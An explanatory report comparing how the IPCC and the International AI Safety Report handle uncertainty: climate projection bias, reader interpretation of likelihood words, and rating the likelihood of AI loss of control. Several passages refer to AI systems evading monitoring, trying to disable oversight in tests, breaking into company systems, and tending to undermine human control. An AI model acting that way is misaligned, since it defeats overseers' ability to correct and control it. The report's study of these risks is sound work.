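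Brysse and colleagues used a 1992 episode to illustrate scientists' fear of false alarms. NASA scientists warned that a large hole in the ozone layer could open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was unusually warm, no hole formed, and newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf. A spokesman said NASA would issue no more such press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". The chemistry behind the warning was sound, and an Arctic ozone hole formed in 2011. Brysse and colleagues knew of no comparable case in which environmentalists had attacked scientists for being too calm.

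To test their idea, they gathered earlier comparisons between projections and measurements. In its 2001 assessment, the IPCC projected a sea-level rise of less than 2 millimetres a year, but the sea rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. Summer sea ice in the Arctic also shrank faster than the models had simulated. Warming since 1990 was within the projected range. The IPCC had worded its findings on hurricanes slightly more strongly than a later group of specialists did. Its first assessment, in 1990, had projected too much warming and too much sea-level rise.

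The evidence leans towards understatement, but it comes from a few reviews that partly used the same data. Brysse and colleagues did not test whether a dislike of drama caused it. They acknowledged that projections could also lag behind events if the climate responds unevenly to steady pressure. They suspected that the tendency is stronger in groups than in individuals, but left this claim, the most relevant to consensus drafting, for others to study.

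In one of their interviews, Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, suggested that for many IPCC scenarios the scientists' own best guesses "were actually worse than those in the report". If so, the IPCC published milder estimates than its scientists believed. But this is one scientist's impression, and his own field was ozone.

### Counting words and comparing projections

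In *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments* (2019), Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues counted the calibrated uncertainty terms in the physical science volume of the IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report. They found that the average confidence level was "medium" and judged the tone "remarkably conservative". In Flinders University's *IPCC undersells climate 'emergency'* (2019), the study's lead author complained that "overstatement of uncertainty" had buried the message that society faces an emergency.

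A word count can't show that the authors were too cautious, because "medium" may be the right average for a field with strong evidence on some questions and weak evidence on others. Statements that express more uncertainty can also be more alarming. In its latest assessment, the IPCC has only low confidence in its projection of a two-metre sea-level rise, but a coastal planner learns more about the danger from that sentence than from a summary that omits the projection.

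Comparing the IPCC's projections with other published ones is more informative. In *Evolution of 21st Century Sea-level Rise Projections*, Garner, Weiss and colleagues (2018) collected 74 studies published since 1983. Most of the studies' upper estimates for high emissions were above the IPCC's. Garner and colleagues thought one possible reason was a bias towards undramatic conclusions. They also noted that the IPCC favoured models that may respond too weakly to changes in the ice, and that it often reported a narrower part of the range.

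The last explanation accounts for some of the gap without any bias. For very high emissions, the Fifth Assessment Report gave a likely range of 0.52 to 0.98 metres of sea level rise, which ends at about the 83rd percentile, while many other researchers report the 95th. If the IPCC's estimates followed a bell curve, their 95th percentile would be about 1.15 metres. An outside team with the same beliefs could therefore publish an upper figure 17 centimetres higher. But some studies since 2013 go as high as 2.5 metres, and the choice of percentile cannot explain a difference that large.

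The other studies could be wrong, so measurements are a better test, and the IPCC has done well against them. In 1996, it projected that the sea would rise by almost 8 centimetres over the next 30 years, and according to Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*, it rose by 9. But the IPCC had underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by more than 2 centimetres, so the total was close partly because it must have overestimated something else by at least 1.

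Regional projections have erred in both directions. In *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations*, Camargo found that observations fell within the projections' 90% confidence interval across 96% of the ocean. The projections tended to be too high for the part of the rise that comes from added water. Scientists have objected when journalists turned "least drama" into a general rule. Reviewers in Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence* pointed out that the 1990 assessment had, if anything, projected slightly too much warming.

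These results support a narrower claim than Brysse and colleagues made. The IPCC has not consistently understated climate change, but it has repeatedly underestimated the ice sheets, which its authors understood poorly and which could do the most damage. Some researchers think the problem persists. A 2026 paper summarised in the International Cryosphere Climate Initiative's *Without Emissions Cuts, A Real Risk of Extreme Sea-level Rise by 2100* (2026) warns that ice-sheet models still miss some processes, and that planners may have to prepare for at least a metre of sea-level rise this century.

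### How an assessment could overstate a risk

An official assessment can make a speculative scenario respectable. A minister who would ignore a blog post about AI escaping human control may take the same scenario seriously in a report with the names of 29 countries in it, even if the writers hedge every sentence.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) give reasons to worry about the underlying literature. They selected 81 papers on existential risk from AI from two large databases of academic journals, and at least two of the three researchers read each paper. They found many bold claims with little support, including speculative calculations of catastrophic tipping points. A considerable share of the papers tied loss of control to machines becoming conscious or self-aware, and few examined the companies, infrastructure and political choices that would determine how people use AI. Bareis and colleagues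 argue that calling such futures plausible draws political attention away from present harms, which need it more.

Bareis and colleagues' review was not about the International AI Safety Report, and some of its criticism doesn't fit the report. The report's definition of loss of control does not require consciousness, and deployment is one of its three conditions. Bareis and colleagues searched for papers about existential or catastrophic risk, so they probably missed most of the laboratory experiments behind the report's chapter. They searched in September 2024, long before AI agents broke into real companies' systems. Their political analysis is also weak in places. They credit JD Vance's ties to technology investors with helping to bring existential risk to the centre of American policy, although Vance's speech in Paris was dismissive of AI safety.

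The choice of people can also tilt an assessment. Bareis and colleagues describe Bengio as an influential spokesperson on existential risk and cite his appointment to chair a European working group as a sign of the existential-risk movement's influence. The same objection applies to the International AI Safety Report, where he has the final say. But the report's advisers have also included prominent sceptics. One of them, Arvind Narayanan, co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that people can keep control of AI without "drastic policy interventions" or technical breakthroughs. Narayanan's role as a senior adviser does not show how much he influenced the report.

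Describing two camps can also mislead. The 2026 likelihood statement gives each side one clause, whatever its share of the field. This would overstate the risk if only a tiny minority of experts were worried, but the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues suggests otherwise. It would understate the risk if only a tiny minority were sceptical.

The book chapter *Scientific consensus-seeking* describes a related objection to the IPCC from political philosophers, who say its search for consensus hides legitimate disagreement. Hiding disagreement could make either a disputed danger or a disputed reassurance look settled.

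### Is the AI report too alarming or too mild?

Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee to the report's own panel, called the interim edition's language "excessively negative". The report's restriction to risks adds to this impression. In his seminar slides, *2025 AI Safety Report*, Knott notes that the report acknowledges AI's many benefits but "is not about those". A list of dangers can describe each one accurately and still leave a reader gloomier than a full account of the technology would. Bengio and his writers have not covered benefits in equal depth, but the January 2025 edition added the assurance that AI usually helps people.

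No panel member recorded the opposite complaint, that the text is too mild, in the interim report. The case for it rests mostly on what the text's contributors have written elsewhere. Stephen Casper, who helped write the 2026 edition, co-edited the July 2026 Singapore document, which is more alarming about loss of control. Casper and Mindermann also gave loss of control its own section under risk assessment, separate from the general evaluation of AI systems. Bengio also speaks more strongly in his own name than in the assessments he leads.

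This is similar to what Shanklin said about the IPCC, and it suggests that the drafting process restrains the people who run it. That doesn't mean the report understates the risk. If Bengio is more worried than most researchers, a fair summary of the field should be milder than his own opinion. The Singapore document also came out five months after the February edition, and by then the evidence had changed.

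### What would count as evidence of bias?

If a catastrophe does not happen, that is only weak evidence that an earlier estimate was too high. Suppose one panel puts the chance of a severe loss of control within five years at 20%, another puts it at 1%, and an official trusts them equally. If five years pass without one, the official's confidence in the more worried panel should fall only from 50% to 0.80 ÷ (0.80 + 0.99), or about 45%. If one does happen, that confidence should rise to 0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.01), or about 95%, but by then it may be too late to use the answer. As with NASA's ozone warning, critics could wrongly treat the years without a catastrophe as proof of alarmism.

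Another possible sign of bias is a long run of revisions in one direction. If a panel uses all its evidence well, nobody should be able to predict whether its next estimate will be higher or lower. The IPCC's global sea-level ranges, as listed by Garner and colleagues, show that this test can easily mislead.

| IPCC assessment | Rise by about 2100 | What the range covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 0.31–1.1 m | Extremes across scenarios |
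| 1996 | 0.13–0.94 m | Extremes across scenarios |
| 2001 | 0.09–0.88 m | Extremes across scenarios |
| 2007 | 0.18–0.59 m | 5th to 95th percentile across scenarios |
| 2013 | 0.26–0.82 m | "Likely" range across scenarios |

By 2007, the IPCC's top figure had fallen three times in a row, and a reader might have concluded that the IPCC had started out too alarmed. The figure rose again in 2013, although the new range covered a smaller share of the possible outcomes. The definition of loss of control has also changed between reports, which makes "low-likelihood" and "modest-likelihood" similarly hard to compare.

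Private estimates would be more useful. The AI report's writers and panel members could write down their own views before discussing them, as the IPCC's guidance recommends, and publish the results anonymously. Readers could then see whether the agreed sentence was milder or stronger than the typical contributor's opinion, though not whether the contributors were right.

Readers can also check the smaller claims on which a judgement rests. In February 2026, the Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report* noted that the report's writers thought AI agents could not yet act alone for long enough to make loss of control a reality, though this was changing rapidly. METR's November measurements suggest that agents were improving even faster than the writers had assumed. The January 2025 edition was also out of date before it was published. Both editions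 understated what AI could do, but these errors don't show how likely an AI system is to use its abilities against its overseers.

### Does the climate record carry over to AI?

In 2007, the IPCC authors had a number for only part of the likely sea-level rise, and that number, 59 centimetres, distracted readers from the part they had omitted. The AI report gives no number for the likelihood of loss of control, so it has no similar figure to distract readers. Its writers have also kept the risk in the report even though it is hard to quantify, including when they narrowed the report's scope in 2026.

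Pressure to write only what everyone accepts is more likely to affect AI reports as well. The 2026 edition merges the more worried groups of experts, which is the kind of loss that Oppenheimer and colleagues would predict, though the writers may have just wanted a shorter sentence.

Climate science and AI research also differ in culture. Brysse and colleagues trace some of the caution in climate science to geology, where researchers long distrusted explanations involving sudden catastrophes. Some palaeontologists resisted the idea that a meteorite had killed the dinosaurs partly because it was so dramatic. AI research has no such tradition, and several hundred researchers and public figures have signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI. The general scientific preference for restraint presumably still affects the report's writers, who face accusations of alarmism, but they also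 have colleagues who think the danger is urgent.

AI also changes much faster than the climate, so even unbiased writers will tend to understate what it can do if their evidence is months old at publication. More frequent updates would correct errors caused by delay, but not those caused by excessive caution.

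## How do readers understand hedged likelihoods and reported disagreement?

Readers tend to interpret probability words as closer to even odds than writers intend. In one experiment with IPCC sentences, the typical reader took "very unlikely" to mean about a one-in-three chance, although the official definition is at most 10%. Wording also affects whether readers think about an event happening or not happening, even when the probability is the same. Reports of expert disagreement can weaken belief in a claim, but the average effect is small. Most of this research concerns climate, health and food, so applying it to loss of control of AI requires some inference.

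### How far readers were from the official meanings

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por gave 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. The volunteers estimated the probability each sentence was meant to convey, and the lowest and highest values that would fit. One group saw only the words. Another could open the IPCC's table of what each likelihood term means. Two more groups saw a numerical range beside each term, the official range for one group and a narrower range for the other.

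A 2014 follow-up collected almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. Budescu (2016) summarised the results for an IPCC meeting in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*. Each participant read eight sentences, either with the table of meanings or with the numbers in the sentences themselves.

| Term | Official meaning | 2009 median, no numbers in sentence | 2009 median, numbers in sentence | 2014 answers in official range, no numbers in sentence | 2014 answers in official range, numbers in sentence |
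|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% | 19% | 37% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% | 38% | 48% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% | 37% | 43% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% | 16% | 32% |

In 2009, when the sentence included no numbers, readers' median estimate was the same for "unlikely" and "very unlikely". If readers miss that distinction, they will probably also miss the one between a "low" and a "modest" likelihood.

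Double negatives may have made the 2009 results for the low terms look worse than they should. Budescu and colleagues had rewritten four sentences so that each term appeared equally often, and some ended up with two negatives, such as a claim that it is "very unlikely" that heatwaves "will not continue to become more frequent". But they found no systematic difference between sentences with the same term, and some of the other sentences were simpler, including one about an abrupt change in the Atlantic circulation.

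The problem also occurs in languages other than English. In all 25 samples of the later study, readers' estimates were closer to 50% than the authors intended. The size of the gap varies by language, and Chinese readers have strayed further from the official meanings than British readers. Printing the numbers made interpretations more alike across languages, which would be useful in a report for dozens of governments.

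### Why a table of meanings is not enough

Access to the table helped only a little in 2009. For the four terms above, 6% of readers' ranges fell entirely within the official limits without the table, compared with 14% with it. Putting numbers in the sentence worked better, reducing the share of best estimates outside the official range from 53% to 41%. Even so, more than half of the readers who saw these numbers put "very unlikely" above 10%, although the sentence gave a limit of 10% or lower.

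Budescu thinks the official ranges are partly to blame, because they define "very likely" and "very unlikely" much more narrowly than people do in ordinary speech. He and others based new limits on how Americans use the words. About 40% of Australian and British readers' answers matched these limits, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. But a broader "very unlikely" would be less useful for catastrophes, where the difference between 1% and 10% matters a lot.

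Officials may also know a different scale. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested US intelligence guidelines on 924 people. Those guidelines define "very unlikely" as 5–20%, so an intelligence analyst and a climate adviser could each follow their own field's rules and disagree about what the same sentence means.

IPCC authors had mixed reactions to the 2014 study. Verma, Howgego and Padma reported that N. H. Ravindranath, who helped draft that year's summary on cutting emissions, saw no need for change because none of the policymakers at its launch had "raised any serious objection". The lack of objections is weak evidence that the policymakers had understood the terms, because people who misread a word usually assume that everyone else reads it the same way and so have no reason to object. Budescu and colleagues call this assumption an "illusion of communication".

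Specialists also interpret "likely" in different ways. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* (2025) reports that 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took the word to mean 50% or less, including one who put it at 8 slopes in 100. This may be because even a 10% chance of setting off an avalanche seems high to someone who has to cross the slope. AI researchers may use the word similarly, so an expert who calls loss of control "likely" may mean 10% or 80%.

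### The same number can point in opposite directions

"It is unlikely" and "there is a small possibility" suggest roughly the same probability, but the first draws attention to the chance that the event won't happen and the second to the chance that it will. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, by Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, reports eight experiments on such phrases with 4,150 people. In one experiment, 481 British residents each saw one of the two phrases in several tasks.

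| | "Unlikely" | "A small possibility" |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability | 24% | 19% |
| Chose a reason why a flood would not happen | 97% | 20% |
| Thought a scientist who used the phrase disagreed with colleagues | 48% | 22% |
| Linked the phrase to a sea-level rise outside the models' range | 60% | 11% |

Readers gave "unlikely" a slightly higher probability than the alternative wording, but they were far more inclined to respond to it by explaining why the event would not happen. Many also took the word as a sign of disagreement. People often say "unlikely" to contradict someone who sounds too sure, and readers seem to make that association even when nobody is arguing.

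Readers inferred about as much scientific agreement from a numerical probability as from a positive phrase like "a small probability". In another experiment, 802 people read how likely the IPCC considered it that warming would reach 3°C. When the wording was "unlikely", they thought on average that 42 out of 100 scientists would agree, compared with 59 for "a small probability" and 62 for "a 10–33% probability". The wording made no clear difference to how concerned they were, although in a later experiment "a small probability" caused more concern than "unlikely".

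The direction of a phrase can also affect decisions. Juanchich and colleagues describe an earlier computer game in which players were less likely to evacuate when a landslide was called "unlikely" than when it was said to have "a small probability". In a medical example from Juanchich's slides (2024), 91% of people would recommend a treatment with "a possibility" of working, but only 58% would recommend one with a 30–35% chance.

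Readers who have to put a number on "very unlikely" will probably choose one that is too high, but the phrase also makes them more likely to dismiss the event. An official could therefore overestimate the chance of a disaster and still fail to prepare for it.

### "Cannot be ruled out", "implausible" and "modest-likelihood"

Juanchich and colleagues did not test these three phrases, but their sentence-completion test is easy to try on them. The natural way to finish "Loss of control cannot be ruled out, because..." is with a reason for worry, such as "models have already evaded monitoring". The phrase directs attention to the event happening, although it gives no likelihood. Readers may therefore find the January 2025 AI report's passage on extremely rapid progress and the IPCC's sentence about two metres of sea-level rise more alarming than the writers intended.

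"Implausible" prompts readers to think of reasons to doubt the risk, such as "people can switch the systems off". Like "unlikely", it probably also sounds like disagreement. That suits a sentence about sceptics, who do disagree with other experts. Juanchich and colleagues themselves accept negative terms where a writer wants to convey that a claim lacks support. "Implausible" would be a poor choice for an agreed finding that the risk is small but real.

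It is less clear how readers understand "modest-likelihood". When told "the likelihood is low", 86% of readers chose a reason why a flood would not happen, compared with 43% for "there is a small probability". The interim AI report's "low-likelihood" resembles the first phrase. "Modest" is less negative than "low", so the change to "modest" in January 2025 may have made readers think more about loss of control happening, even if they would have assigned both phrases the same probability. The effect was probably small, because both versions also stated that the risk deserved attention.

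Drafters may value this flexibility. Dhami and Mandel note in *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers* that the direction of a phrase can help people express uncertainty while saving face. Panel members who cannot agree on a number may still accept a word that leans slightly one way.

### Disagreement compared with a numerical range

"Experts disagree about the risk" and "the risk is between 5% and 20%" both express uncertainty, but readers often react to them differently. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) covers 68 experiments with 38,947 participants. It examined whether uncertainty made people believe a message less, find it less credible or become less willing to follow its advice. It concluded that reported disagreement had negative effects or none, ranges and probabilities had positive effects or none, and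 admitting gaps in knowledge had mixed effects.

Their table of results includes a few exceptions. In one study, numerical ranges raised trust in the source but lowered its perceived expertise. In another, reported disagreement improved people's view of the state of the science. Many of the studies had small samples.

One explanation from Gustafson and Rice is that disagreement gives readers evidence against a claim, whereas a range only makes the claim less exact. People also seem to dislike conflicting information more than vague information. In an experiment about a medicine, described in *Conflictive Uncertainty* (2025), participants gave conflicting sources an average credibility rating of 38 and sources with ambiguous information a rating of 49. When the sources were doctors, the ratings rose to 51 and 62, but the gap remained.

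Newer evidence makes the contrast between disagreement and ranges look weaker. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) combined results from 43 articles. Disagreement shifted attitudes against the message by 0.12 standard deviations, and technical uncertainty, which includes numerical ranges, by 0.15. A shift of 0.12 would move a typical reader from the 50th percentile to about the 45th. The figure for technical uncertainty comes from only three studies, so it does not show that ranges do more harm than disagreement. Neither significantly affected credibility, while admitting gaps in knowledge raised it slightly.

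These experiments mostly measured persuasion, and a less persuaded reader is not necessarily worse informed. Reports of disagreement about whether vaccines cause autism mislead people, because scientists largely agree that they do not. But experts are divided about how likely loss of control is, so a reader who becomes less certain after learning this has understood the report. A more useful test would check whether readers understand how expert opinion is divided, but Gustafson and Rice left out experiments on comprehension.

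### Effects on trust

A panel has little reason to hide uncertainty to protect its reputation. In *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026) combined 28 studies and found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source. Of those studies, 23 found no significant effect. However, most used invented situations without a real communicator, and people may react differently to a body they already know and distrust.

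Vague wording about uncertainty seems to reduce readers' trust more than a numerical range does. Scimex's *Numbers speak louder than words when communicating uncertainty in statistics* describes a study of COVID figures with more than 10,000 people in 12 countries. A numerical range slightly reduced trust in the figures but not in their source, while a bare statement that the number could be higher or lower reduced trust in both. The AI report's "uncertain likelihood" is closer to the bare statement, although it concerns a forecast rather than a published statistic.

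How readers respond also depends on their existing opinions. In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) expected hedging to reduce trust more among people whose beliefs the evidence supports. If that applies to AI, hedges about loss of control may reduce trust more among worried readers than among sceptical ones. Reported disagreement can also polarise readers. In one vaccine experiment that Gustafson and Rice reviewed, reports of scientific disagreement made supporters of vaccines more supportive and opponents less supportive.

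Research on statements about AI risk gives only indirect evidence about hedging. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports answers from 89 people who attended a two-sided discussion of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at Harvard in March 2026. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment, if AI development continued unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. Among people who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them. Among self-described experts, none raised their estimates and 20% lowered them.

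The event had no comparison group, attracted people who were already worried, and didn't test different wordings. Still, it suggests that newcomers' estimates can change a lot in one evening. Officials who are new to AI may be similarly impressionable, so the first description of loss of control they read could matter more than later corrections.

### Which hedges reached the news

Most people learn about these reports from the press, which may shorten a sentence of hedges to a clause. The following examples do not measure the coverage as a whole.

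In *AI Safety Report 2026*, the German technology outlet heise wrote that AI systems had become better at operating autonomously, "although the risk of loss of control still exists". That sentence omits the disagreement among experts and the judgement that current systems could not cause loss of control. "Still exists" is compatible with any probability above zero, but it makes a possible future danger sound like a present one. The Irish Examiner, by contrast, included the judgement about current systems.

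MLex's *AI risks grow as mitigation solutions struggle to keep up, scientists say* (2026) summarised the report in one sentence about growing capabilities, real-world harms and the difficulty of managing risks. That sentence omitted loss of control, and with it the hedges about that risk, though MLex reproduced the executive summary below it.

Journalists also quote the report's Chair, Bengio, who can speak without the report's hedges. He told Transformer that "we can't be in total denial about those risks" because evidence for them was starting to appear. In that remark, he gave no likelihood and did not mention experts who find loss of control implausible.

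Reporters rarely have room to quote a likelihood statement in full, as the 2025 Singapore document did, and some leave out uncertainty to keep a story simple. But Gustafson and Rice cite research showing that caveats in press releases lead to more caveats in news stories. Putting a hedge in an AI report's press release, in a sentence short enough to copy, could therefore make it more likely to appear in the news.

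## Could loss of control be assessed on a scale like the IPCC's?

Loss of control could be assessed only in part on a scale like the IPCC's. If the International AI Safety Report had followed the IPCC's rules in February 2026, it could not have called loss of control "likely", "unlikely" or anything else on the likelihood scale. It could only have reported limited evidence and low agreement. But it could have given a confidence level to findings on some narrower questions, such as whether the relevant capabilities will keep improving.

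### Working through the rules

The February 2026 likelihood statement is too vague to rate because it gives no date by which loss of control would occur. This example instead rates an invented finding: "General-purpose AI systems will cause active loss of control by 2040." The ratings are illustrative, and another assessor might choose different ones.

1. **Rate the evidence.** In February 2026 it consisted mostly of theoretical arguments and laboratory tests, many of which researchers had designed to provoke bad behaviour. Bengio and colleagues themselves considered it insufficient to show whether that behaviour would grow into loss of control. The evidence is therefore "limited".
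2. **Rate the agreement.** Expert opinion "varies greatly", so agreement is "low".
3. **Derive a confidence level.** The IPCC's rules allow none for this combination, so authors would report only the two ratings.
4. **Check whether a likelihood term is allowed.** For a single event, authors need high or very high confidence. Here they have no confidence level at all, so they cannot use a likelihood term.

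The finding would then read: "General-purpose AI systems may cause active loss of control by 2040 (limited evidence, low agreement)."

The IPCC accepts likelihoods based on formal surveys of experts, but it still expects high confidence in the result. A large survey of AI researchers can reliably show what they believe without being solid evidence of what AI systems will do.

Some readers would take "limited evidence" of danger as a sign of safety. To address a similar problem, Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest stating both sides of a risk, such as the chance of dying and the chance of surviving. A panel could add the statement "AI systems will remain under human control until 2040 (limited evidence, low agreement)." This has the same rating as the statement that control will be lost, because the sceptics cannot test their prediction either.

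The statement that existing systems could not cause loss of control would have rated higher. Given how often AI agents still failed in tests in late 2025, a panel could reasonably have had medium or high confidence in it. The panel would have to rate the statement again for the much more capable agents of late 2026.

### Rating the three conditions separately

IPCC authors rate findings separately when one depends on another. Loss of control depends on capability, propensity and deployment, so a panel could draft a statement for each. The statements and ratings below are also illustrations, based on the evidence in the February 2026 edition.

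| Condition | Illustrative statement | Evidence | Agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI systems will keep getting better at planning, acting alone and evading oversight until 2030 | Medium | High | Medium confidence |
| Propensity | AI systems able to undermine human control would tend to do so without being told to | Limited | Low | No confidence level |
| Deployment | By 2030, organisations will give highly capable AI agents enough access to do serious harm | Medium | Medium | Medium confidence |

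The capability statement is based on measured trends. The computing power used to train the largest models had grown about fivefold a year, and Bengio and colleagues considered continued growth technically feasible until around 2030. Most experts expected AI to keep improving. But the statement covers only the direction of change. A claim that AI will be capable enough for loss of control by 2030 would get no confidence level, because experts do not agree on how capable it would have to be.

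The evidence on propensity is the weakest of the three. Researchers did not know whether existing methods of correcting misaligned behaviour would keep working as AI systems became more capable. The break-ins of summer 2026 are better evidence than most laboratory tests, but they do not show how a far more capable system would behave. The words "without being told to" matter because people could also direct an AI system to undermine control. Bengio and colleagues note that some might do so out of malice, and others because they had become attached to an AI system and thought its restrictions were wrong.

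Bengio and colleagues distinguish three aspects of deployment: how critical the setting is, what an AI system can reach from it, and what the system has permission to do. Organisations also adopt AI at different speeds. Software developers took up AI coding assistants within one to four years of their release, while hospitals often need three to five years to adopt a diagnostic system after it has matched human accuracy in research. Agents will therefore probably get broad permissions in software companies well before they do in hospitals.

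The separate ratings show that the biggest gap in knowledge is in predicting how capable systems will behave. An official who saw only the overall rating might conclude that nobody knows anything about loss of control. Readers cannot multiply the separate ratings to get an overall probability, because "medium confidence" is not a number.

### What an average hides

A panel that wanted a number anyway could ask its members for estimates and combine them. Suppose 12 of 20 experts put the chance of loss of control by 2040 at 0.5%, and the other 8 put it at 20%. The mean is (12 × 0.5% + 8 × 20%) ÷ 20, or 8.3%. The median is 0.5%, because both middle estimates come from the larger group. The geometric mean, which multiplies all 20 estimates and takes the twentieth root, is (0.005¹² × 0.2⁸)^(1/20), or about 2.2%.

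| Figure | Value | Narrowest IPCC term |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.5% | Exceptionally unlikely |
| Geometric mean | 2.2% | Extremely unlikely |
| Mean | 8.3% | Very unlikely |
| The concerned group's own estimate | 20% | Unlikely |

The choice of formula for averaging the experts' estimates determines the term, and none of the terms shows that the experts fall into two groups whose estimates differ 40-fold. Nobody on the panel believes either average, 8.3% or 2.2%. Even the eight worried experts would have to call the event "unlikely", a word few people would use for a one-in-five chance of disaster.

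Each formula can be defended. An official who trusts all 20 experts equally and has to act on one number should use the mean. Extreme answers have little effect on the median, but it can jump when a few experts change their estimates. If three experts moved from 0.5% to 20%, the median would rise from 0.5% to 20%, while the mean would rise only to 11.2%. The geometric mean is sensitive to very small estimates. If one sceptic changed 0.5% to one in a million, the geometric mean would fall by about a third, to 1.4%, while the mean would hardly move.

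A drafter could avoid the problem by writing "Twelve of the 20 experts put the chance at 0.5%, and eight put it at 20%." Such a split may also mean that the experts are answering different questions. On loss of control, some might be thinking of a week-long incident and others of human extinction. Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016) write in *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"* that two schools of thought with ranges that do not overlap may be a sign of ambiguity in the question or in what the experts know. They would normally go back to the experts before combining the estimates.

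### Weighting experts by their test scores

These averages also give a careful expert and an overconfident one equal weight. In *structured expert judgement*, organisers first test how well experts judge their own uncertainty, then give more weight to those who do it well. *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2019) applied this method to the ice sheets, for which the IPCC had struggled to give a worst case.

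Twenty-two ice specialists attended two-day workshops in Washington or near London in 2018. For each quantity, such as how much ice Greenland would discharge into the sea by 2100, they gave a low value, a middle estimate and a high value. They were supposed to be 90% sure that the true value lay between the low and high values.

The experts also answered 16 test questions from their own field whose answers the organisers could find. If an expert's 90% ranges are accurate, about 14 of the 16 answers should fall inside them. An expert who misses six or more is almost certainly overconfident, since one with accurate ranges would miss that many only about once in 300 tests. Experts also scored points for narrow ranges, which are more useful, but accuracy counted far more.

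Only eight of the 22 experts met the minimum standard for accuracy, and the rest received no weight. The cutoff with the best combined score would have left two experts. Bamber and colleagues chose a looser cutoff so that both workshops would be represented.

For warming of 5°C by 2100, the experts' weighted estimates gave a median of 51 centimetres of sea-level rise from the ice sheets, with a 5% chance of more than 178 centimetres. Bamber and colleagues then added the other causes of sea-level rise and found a 5% chance that the total would exceed 2.38 metres. This gives coastal planners a probability for a rise that the IPCC says only "cannot be ruled out". The probability still depends on what the experts know, and their ranges were wider than in a similar exercise six years earlier, probably because research had revealed how complicated the ice was.

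The method has a reasonable record. Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke cite an independent analysis of 62 studies that used it. The analysis set the experts' weights using some of the test questions and checked those weights on the rest. Weighting experts by performance generally worked better than weighting them equally.

Good test questions would be harder to find for AI. Organisers could ask experts to predict a new model's score on a benchmark, or how often it will try to disable monitoring in a test whose results are still unpublished. Accurate predictions would show that an expert understands current models. But nobody has yet lost control of an advanced AI system in the February 2026 sense, so no question with a known answer can test the most important judgement, which is how likely that is to happen. The ice specialists had not seen a modern ice sheet collapse either, but they could be tested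 on the same physical processes that will determine how ice sheets change. By contrast, an AI system in 2040 may work quite differently from today's systems.

The choice of questions could also decide the result. People who expected fast AI progress would score well on questions about its pace, and sceptics would score well on questions about predicted disasters that never happened. Weighting would also create a diplomatic problem, because governments nominate the members of the Expert Advisory Panel and few would want their nominee's opinion to have a weight of zero.

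### Scenarios and forecasts in the 2026 edition

The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report contains scenarios and numerical forecasts, but only of what AI will be able to do. The OECD developed four scenarios for 2030 and considered all of them plausible, but gave no probabilities. The last column below illustrates what each scenario might imply for loss of control, and does not come from the OECD or the Safety Report.

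| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Historical comparison | Capable enough for loss of control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Do some tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with much help | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 | Probably not |
| Progress slows | Useful assistants that cannot robustly learn new skills | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s | Probably not |
| Progress continues | Do many professional tasks that take people a month, with little supervision | Moore's law in computer chips | Possibly |
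| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive work and pursue broad strategic goals | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 | Probably |

By METR's measurements, AI agents had roughly reached the level of the "stalls" scenario by November 2026. That scenario would describe 2030 only if progress stopped almost immediately.

The Forecasting Research Institute supplied forecasts of specific milestones. Its experts gave a 50% chance that AI models would solve 55% of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics questions, by 2027, and 75% by 2030. Models had already reached 94% by September 2026, according to *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, an October review of AI forecasts by the writer Benjamin Todd.

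A forecast about faster AI research is more closely related to loss of control. In a pilot study that Bengio and colleagues describe, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two years. The median estimate was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters.

The chapter on loss of control includes none of these scenarios or figures. In it, Bengio and colleagues say that automating AI research could accelerate loss of control scenarios, and refer readers to the earlier chapter on future capabilities. They had a probability for rapid acceleration and a description of the resulting systems, but did not say what either meant for the likelihood of losing control. The January 2025 edition came closer to doing so, with its conditional statement about extremely rapid progress.

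### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that none of the three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic works for existential risk from AI. They would probably approve of the absence of a number. Narayanan later advised on the 2026 edition, and Kapoor was in its writing group.

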